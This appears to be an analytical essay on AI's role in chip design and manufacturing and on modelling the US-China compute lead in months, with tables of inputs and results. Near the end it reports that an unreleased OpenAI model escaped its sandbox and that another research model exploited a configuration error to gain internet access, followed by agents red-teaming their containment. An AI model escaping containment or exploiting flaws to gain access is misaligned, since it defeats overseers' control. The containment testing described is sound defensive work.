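Google's AlphaChip has the longest record. It places the large blocks of a circuit, such as memory, on a chip one at a time, and learns by trial and error from a score that rewards short wiring and penalises crowding. A 2021 paper in *Nature* claimed that it produced layouts at least as good as human ones in under six hours. In *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024), Goldie, Mirhoseini and Google's Jeff Dean, who all worked on AlphaChip, report that Google used 10, 15 and 25 AlphaChip layouts in three successive TPUs, and 7 in a general-purpose processor. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* adds that the chip company MediaTek has extended the method for its own products.

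Chip-design researchers have disputed the *Nature* paper for years. Igor Markov argues in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* that the paper withheld critical steps and most of the inputs others would need to reproduce it. Goldie and colleagues reply that the main test Markov relied on used a weakened version of their system. They say the testers did not pre-train it on earlier chips, used a twentieth as many programs to collect experience, and stopped its training early. They also point out that Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells competing design software, and had co-written one of the studies he reviewed.

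A revised version of *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023) reports further tests, using the pre-trained model that Google released in 2024, about ten times as many programs to collect experience, and more modern chip designs. Human experts still did better, and so did simulated annealing, an older method that tries random changes and mostly keeps the ones that help. Both needed far less computing. Google says that AlphaChip beat two commercial tools in a blind internal comparison in 2020, by 13 to 4 and 15 to 1, but that the vendors' licences forbid public comparisons. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi, quoted in *Communications of the ACM*, says that outsiders can neither verify Google's claims nor call them wrong.

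Google has little reason to put bad layouts into chips its business depends on, so AlphaChip's layouts are probably at least good enough. The evidence that they are better than any alternative is much weaker. The effect on the compute lead depends mainly on how much faster the finished chips run because of AlphaChip, which can't be worked out from a count of layouts. Researchers are still trying to reach the level that Google claimed in 2021. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) criticises AlphaChip for needing too much trial and error and proposes learning from experts' layouts instead.

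Language models can work on a chip's logic as well as its layout. Researchers at Berkeley built ArchAgent on AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind program in which language models write code and automatic tests select the best. Tom's Hardware's *AI is starting to out-design chip engineers in narrow areas* reports that in two days ArchAgent found a new rule for what a processor should keep in its fast memory. The rule beat the previous best by 5.3 per cent on a set of Google's workloads. On an older benchmark that people had already optimized for thoroughly, ArchAgent needed 18 days to gain 0.9 per cent. A laggard using the same tools on less refined chips might therefore gain more from them than the leader.

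### OpenAI's chip

The strongest case from 2026 is Jalapeño, an inference chip that OpenAI developed with the chip company Broadcom. OpenAI (2026) says the project went from initial design to tape-out in nine months and that its own models sped up parts of the work. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* gives the usual time as one and a half to two years. But Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, count about 16 months from hiring the team to tape-out, which is much closer to normal. AI is also only one possible reason for the speed. Broadcom reuses tested circuits from earlier chips, and Shan and colleagues also credit OpenAI's spending, practical design choices and talented engineers.

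OpenAI has published some results for individual circuits. Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon* lists improvements of 10 to 56 per cent over human-designed versions of three arithmetic circuits, and area savings of 8 and 10 per cent in two larger units. If a unit fills half the chip, a 10 per cent saving frees 5 per cent of the chip. These useful gains are close to the 9 per cent in Dean's forecast. The architecture, which people chose, probably explains more of the chip's performance.

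On the models that Shan and colleagues saw it run, Jalapeño produced more text per unit of electricity than any chip on sale that they had tested, and more than Nvidia first reported for Rubin, its newest generation of chips. OpenAI supplied the numbers, though the analysts watched the runs in its laboratory. Electricity currently limits OpenAI more than money does, so a more efficient chip gives it extra compute from the same data centres.

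Jalapeño also shows how little a fast design helps if production is slow. The chip taped out in November 2025, and Shan and colleagues expect production to increase gradually during 2027, with most of the output late in the year. That puts at least 14 months between tape-out and production in quantity. If design normally takes 18 months, cutting it to nine shortens the whole process from 32 months to 23, and even an instant design would leave 14. A leader that started a new chip on the first day of an 18-month explosion and kept to Jalapeño's schedule would get it in quantity about five months after the explosion ended.

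AI may contribute more through the software that runs on new chips, because software doesn't have to be manufactured. Shan and colleagues report that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, wrote efficient low-level programs for a technique that OpenAI had never used on the chip, without help from the engineers who normally write them. At some settings, the chip's output more than doubled in under two weeks. A company with good coding agents can therefore make a new kind of chip useful much sooner, regardless of who manufactured it.

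The start-up Architect Labs goes further than OpenAI, claiming that two people wrote the specification for its Redwood chip and AI did the rest in under two weeks. Nobody has manufactured Redwood. The design runs on a reprogrammable chip, and its claimed advantage over an Nvidia product is a projection.

### The factory

There is much less evidence on fabrication. Davidson and colleagues cite no measured gain from AI in chip factories, and Dean's forecast covers better designs, not better factories. Davidson and colleagues briefly mention that better manufacturing processes could let the same fabs produce more chips. The quickest such improvement would probably be in yield, the share of printed chips that work.

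Raising a fab's yield, the share of its chips that work, produces more chips from the same machines without the years needed to build a new fab. A fab with an 80 per cent yield can increase its output by at most a quarter this way, while one with a 30 per cent yield could more than triple it. SMIC, China's main chip manufacturer, has lower yields than TSMC, according to the AI Futures Project, so it has more room to improve. But TSMC has records from years of successful production, and an AI would probably learn more from those than from SMIC's.

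Automated research is less likely to bring quick gains in lithography, the printing of circuit patterns with light. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML has managed to build machines that use it. A company that wants to replace those machines has to reinvent thousands of parts that only work together, and it has to build new mirrors and light sources before AI can test them.

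### Who gains from better chips

A leader with the best AI and access to TSMC can have its better chip designs manufactured, while a Chinese laggard can't use TSMC's factories. Anthropic argues that advanced AI will shorten research cycles in semiconductors, so a lead in AI will widen the lead in chips. It cites an analysis that puts Nvidia's yearly output of compute at 25 times Huawei's and projects that the ratio will reach 50 to one in 2027, mostly for reasons unrelated to automated research.

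The effect is weaker between American companies, because chip makers sell to competing AI laboratories. Google competes with Anthropic in AI, yet Anthropic has committed to using several gigawatts of Google's TPUs. Nvidia trains its internal design models on its own engineering records, which no AI laboratory has, but it sells the resulting chips to nearly every laboratory. Synopsys plans to make a set of AI agents for chip design generally available by the end of 2026, according to *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* (Downing, 2026). Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), a Chinese analysis of the industry, concludes that the real barrier is data, because companies keep most actual designs to themselves. A laboratory that designs its own chips, as OpenAI now does, can keep the gain for itself only if it also secures factory capacity.

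Davidson and colleagues expect the balance of power to depend on which feedback loop drives progress. A software explosion favours whoever already has the most chips, probably one American company. If chip technology also matters, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands gain influence because their companies control parts of the loop. If progress depends on building more factories, power spreads across the industrial base, and countries such as China and the Gulf states could do well because they can build quickly.

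The same tools could help China replace the equipment it can't import. In *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, Dean (posting as romeo, 2025) estimates that ASML used about 300,000 working years and $30 billion on research between 2000 and 2024. In *Compute Forecast*, he projects that the leader will have 300,000 automated researchers in early 2027. A laggard with half as many could supply ASML's 300,000 working years in two years, even if each copy worked no faster than a person. That comparison is too favorable to the laggard, because the machines still have to be built and tested, and every copy working on lithography is one fewer working on algorithms. But a project that expects the race to last ten years might still move some copies to lithography.

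### Why a slow race favours China

The AI Futures Project expects China to depend partly on smuggled chips and wafers in 2027 and 2028. Huawei can design chips almost as good as Nvidia's H100, but it has relied on wafers from TSMC. Even with Taiwanese wafers and Korean memory, Huawei's newest system needs about twice the wafer and memory area of Nvidia's for the same performance. It would probably need even more with Chinese wafers and memory.

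A later intelligence explosion would give China more time to make its own chips. The AI Futures Project thinks China could make significant numbers of them in the early 2030s if American enforcement of export controls stays mediocre, in which case the American lead shrinks to almost nothing by 2030. If Washington also restricts equipment and components, the project thinks China could reach that point in the late 2030s, and the lead lasts until 2035 or beyond. China has plenty of cheap electricity, but this gives it little advantage while it lacks the chips to use it.

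*A 2032 Takeoff Story* describes how China might overtake the West in compute production. China mass-produces chips with its own older-generation lithography machines in 2027 and with its own EUV machines in 2031. Its output of compute, adjusted for quality, rises from a tenth of the Western level to half in six years. Robots then do much of the work of building and running fabs, and in 2032 China has 200 million of them, compared with 40 million in the United States. By early 2034 China makes more compute than the West, at $500 per H100-equivalent, while American companies pay $2,500.

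In the scenario, automated research plays almost no part in the lithography breakthroughs, which come from subsidies, poached staff, cyberattacks and dismantled ASML machines. AI matters mainly through the robots. The chip-production loop therefore favours the country with more factories, and the country that is behind in AI research is ahead in the chip industry that supplies it.

Dean wrote the scenario in three days and has since become less confident in it. After talking to experts, he now treats its lithography dates as about his 30th percentile instead of his median, so he expects China to take longer. Anthropic is more sceptical and sees little evidence that China's efforts will challenge the American lead. It notes that China has no EUV machines and can't make high-bandwidth memory at scale. In arguing for tighter controls, Anthropic assumes that the present lead could still be lost,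 and many of the loopholes it wants closed let China buy or rent foreign chips and equipment today.

Which of these accounts matters depends on the timing of the explosion. In one branch of Dean's scenario, full automation of AI research arrives in early 2033, and the American leader reaches superintelligence within months by moving 100 million H100e to its automated researchers. China's factories are growing faster, but the explosion ends before that makes a difference. In the other branch, the last stretch takes about 18 months or more because AI has to learn from real-world use, and China pulls ahead during that time.

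## A full estimate from chips to months

Estimating a lead in months requires a value for each input in the table. The values come from the estimates compared earlier. The resulting leads are calculated directly from these inputs and are not a published forecast.

| Input | Values used | Explained under |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's research compute ÷ laggard's | 1.5, 2 and 5 | Counting the compute one project can spend on research |
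| Compute elasticity of research speed | 0.5 (human researchers) and 0.78 (automated researchers) | How research speed depends on researchers and experiments |
| Time the leader needs | 18 months, from automated coding to AI that beats top experts in every field | From a faster pace to a lead in months |
| Growth of both projects' compute | None, or doubling every six months | From a faster pace to a lead in months |
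| Laggard's initial delay | None | From a faster pace to a lead in months |
| Delay before methods leak | No leaks, then 12 months, then 4 | How the laggard obtains the leader's advances |

The table has no row for the progress multiplier because it affects the lead only through the 18 months. The experiment bottleneck affects both the 18 months and the elasticity.

### One leader and one laggard

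Suppose the world has 100 million H100e, as Dean expects for the end of 2027. The American leader holds 20 per cent and a merged Chinese project holds 10 per cent.

1. The leader has 20 million H100e and the laggard has 10 million.
2. Both put 41 per cent into experiments and automated researchers, Dean's figure for the leader in late 2027. That gives them 8.2 million and 4.1 million H100e for research, a ratio of 2.
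3. Automated researchers do the work, so the elasticity is 0.78. The leader's research is 2^0.78, or 1.72, times as fast.
4. If neither project adds chips, the laggard needs 18 × 1.72 = 30.9 months. It finishes 12.9 months after the leader.
5. If both projects' compute doubles every six months, the laggard finishes after 23 months, 5 months behind.

The table repeats steps 3 to 5 for the other ratios and for the lower elasticity. The leads are in months.

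| Compute ratio | Fixed compute, elasticity 0.5 | Fixed compute, elasticity 0.78 | Growing compute, elasticity 0.5 | Growing compute, elasticity 0.78 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4.0 | 6.7 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 12.9 | 4.1 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 22.2 | 45.2 | 10.2 | 12.2 |

The columns for growing compute are more realistic over a period as long as 18 months. Dean projects that the leading company's compute will grow 3.4-fold a year, doubling about every seven months. The 45-month lead would require the laggard to work for more than five years without adding any chips.

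### With copying

Now suppose each of the leader's methods leaks to the laggard after a fixed delay. The laggard finishes when it completes the research itself or when the leader's methods have all leaked, whichever comes first.

| Compute ratio | Delay before methods leak | Fixed, 0.5 | Fixed, 0.78 | Growing, 0.5 | Growing, 0.78 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 12 months | 4.0 | 6.7 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
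| 1.5 | 4 months | 4.0 | 4.0 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 12 months | 7.5 | 12.0 | 4.1 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 4 months | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 12 months | 12.0 | 12.0 | 10.2 | 12.0 |
| 5 | 4 months | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

A 12-month delay substantially shortens only two of the twelve leads, those of 22 and 45 months. A four-month delay substantially shortens eight of them and leaves none longer than four months.

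The cap is this strict only if nearly all progress comes from algorithms, as it would in a fast explosion. If compute and algorithms contribute equally, as they have in recent years, a fivefold compute ratio and a four-month delay give a lead of about nine months.

Nobody has measured the delay. Gan infers how much copying matters from two AI Futures Project estimates: how far a rival lags now, and how long it would take to catch up if the leader stopped. If the rival is eight months behind and would need a year to catch up, copying supplies 58 per cent of its progress. If it is four months behind and would still need a year, copying supplies 94 per cent.

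### Where the published leads come from

*AI 2027* puts China three to six months behind. At least three sets of inputs give about that answer.

- Project-level shares of compute give a ratio of 1.5 to 2. With growing compute, the lead is 2.3 to 5 months.
- The leader may need less time. The median steps from the superhuman coder to superintelligence in Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast add up to ten months, not 18. With fixed compute and an elasticity of 0.78, a ratio of 1.5 to 2 then gives 3.7 to 7.2 months.
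- China steals both methods and finished weights in the scenario. If methods leak within three to six months, the lead cannot be much longer than that, whatever the chips would otherwise allow.

So the scenario's figure is consistent with the formula, but that doesn't show which explanation is right. Better security would lengthen the lead if theft is what keeps it short, but would achieve little if project shares do. With a twofold compute ratio and compute doubling every six months, a project that starts level with its rival can never lead by more than six months.

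The lead of 12 to 24 months in Anthropic's essay assumes tighter chip controls and much less distillation. The essay cites an elevenfold American advantage in compute under such controls. If the same ratio held between the two leading projects and compute kept doubling, the lead would be 16 to 19 months, which is within Anthropic's range. This assumes both countries concentrate their chips to the same degree. If only China merged its projects, as in *AI 2027*, the ratio would fall to between 3.3 and 4.4 and the lead to between 7 and 11 months.

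Fixed compute could restore the longer lead, giving 15 to 20 months with ratios of 3.3 to 4.4 and an elasticity of 0.5. In a fast explosion, a lead in Anthropic's range also requires methods to stay secret for about a year. In the essay's other scenario, Chinese laboratories keep distilling American models and renting chips abroad, and are only a few months behind in 2028. The four-month delay gives roughly the same lead.

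The comparison is loose because Anthropic describes the state of competition in 2028, while the formula gives the lag at one milestone. Still, the two published answers differ more on how many chips China can gather and how quickly it can copy than on how research works.

### Which inputs move the answer most

The next table starts from the worked example, with a ratio of 2 and an elasticity of 0.78, and changes one input at a time. With the original inputs, the lead is 12.9 months if compute is fixed and 5 months if it grows.

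| Input changed | Range | Lead with fixed compute (months) | Lead with growing compute (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute ratio | 1.5 to 5 | 6.7 to 45.2 | 2.9 to 12.2 |
| Time the leader needs | 9 to 36 months | 6.5 to 25.8 | 3.7 to 5.8 |
| Delay before methods leak | 4 months to no leaks | 4.0 to 12.9 | 4.0 to 5.0 |
| Laggard's initial delay | 0 to 6 months | 12.9 to 18.9 | 5.0 to 6.0 |
| Compute elasticity | 0.5 to 0.78 | 7.5 to 12.9 | 4.1 to 5.0 |

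The compute ratio matters most in both columns. Much of its range depends on what is being compared. A ratio of 5 describes the two countries, or an American company and a Chinese laboratory that has not merged with others. Recent purchases give no reason to expect a national gap smaller than that. The AI Futures Project cites reports that Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025, and estimates that sanctions make their compute about 60 per cent more expensive. Together these figures imply that Chinese companies bought less than a sixth as much new compute. A ratio of 2 between projects therefore depends heavily on China pooling its chips.

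Growth in compute comes next. It takes almost eight months off the lead in the example and makes the remaining inputs matter much less. If compute is fixed, the time the leader needs is the second most important input, and it is very uncertain. Gan reports that the AI Futures Project's published forecasts for this stretch have medians of 9 to 18 months and 90th percentiles of 3.6 to 15.5 years. Nobody would keep compute fixed for years, so a slow takeoff belongs in the column for growing compute, where even 36 months adds less than one month to the lead.

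The elasticity comes last in the table, although most of the technical argument is about it. Its range here is narrow because it runs between two central estimates, 0.5 and 0.78. Widening the range to 0.22 to 0.95 gives 3 to 16.8 months with fixed compute, which would move the elasticity up to third place. With growing compute it gives 2.3 to 5.4 months, which would move it up to second.

Copying removes most of a large lead but has little effect on a small one. At a ratio of 5 with fixed compute and an elasticity of 0.78, a four-month copying delay cuts the lead from 45 months to four. For an analyst who expects leaks that fast, the other inputs matter only if they imply a lead of less than four months.

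### Common mistakes

The largest error comes from using national compute totals in place of project totals. With growing compute, a fivefold ratio gives a lead of 10 to 12 months, while the ratio of 1.5 to 2 that *AI 2027* assumes between projects gives 2.3 to 5 months. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a tenfold American advantage, which would mean a lead of 15 to 18 months if it held between projects. If China merged its chips as *AI 2027* assumes, the ratio would be 3 to 4 and the lead 7 to 10 months.

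Forecasts that ignore copying overestimate leads, mostly when the compute ratio is high. The formula predicts a 20-month lag for a laboratory with a tenth of the leader's compute, but most estimates put the best open models four to eight months behind. Rivals can also use the leader's models without training a copy. The Japanese company Sakana AI sells a system that switches between publicly available models, and claims that the system reaches the level of Anthropic's Mythos, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Governments can restrict this access, and Axios also reports that the US Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026.

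An elasticity estimated from today's laboratories is too low once software does the research. With fixed compute and a compute ratio of 2, it gives a lead of 7.5 months, while the higher elasticity of 0.78 gives 12.9 months. At a ratio of 5, it understates the lead by half. But 0.78 is too high for years in which people still do most of the work.

Assuming that both projects start level usually understates the lead. With fixed compute, a laggard that starts six months late finishes six months later than it otherwise would, so a compute ratio of 1.5 and an elasticity of 0.5 give a lead of 10 months instead of 4. With growing compute, the same late start raises the lead from 2.3 months to 4.4. If the ratio is 2, the late start and growing compute give a lead of exactly six months at any elasticity, as the replay identity implies.

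Finally, the formula assumes that the leader never pauses, but leading companies paused training in 2026. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI paused frontier training in August and moved resources to safety work after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Anthropic also paused some of its training that year.

OpenAI paused again in September, when a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying it resumed both reinforcement learning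 (training by trial and error) and its own internal use of its frontier models on 1 October. The pause had therefore stopped the work of its best automated researchers as well as its training runs.

If a rival keeps working and does not depend on copying, an 11-day halt to all research shortens the leader's lead by 11 days. That is about 15 per cent of a 2.3-month lead and 3 per cent of a 12.9-month one. Astral Codex Ten estimates that concrete AI safety demands would affect the race by "maybe 1-2%". If that means working 2 per cent more slowly for 18 months, the delay is also about 11 days. The lead shrinks by less if the laggard has to pause for similar reasons when its own models become as capable.

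A pause shortens the lead by less when the laggard is copying the leader's methods. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, since they would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. In the worked example with fixed compute and methods that leak after four months, a leader that pauses for three months still finishes four months ahead if it has more than about four months of work left afterwards, because the laggard runs out of methods to copy and its own research is slower. If only one month of work remains, the lead falls to 1.7 months. Without copying, the three-month pause would shorten the lead by three months whenever it came.

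How long a leader can safely pause depends on which rival the forecaster has in mind. To fit the AI Futures Project's 12-month catch-up time, Gan has to assume the rival does as much research as 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute would produce. The AI Futures Project's earlier figures gave a merged Chinese project half to two-thirds of the leader's compute. A rival six months behind with half the leader's compute would catch a halted leader in six months through its own research, even without copying. A twofold compute lead and a 12-month safety margin therefore cannot both apply to the same rival.
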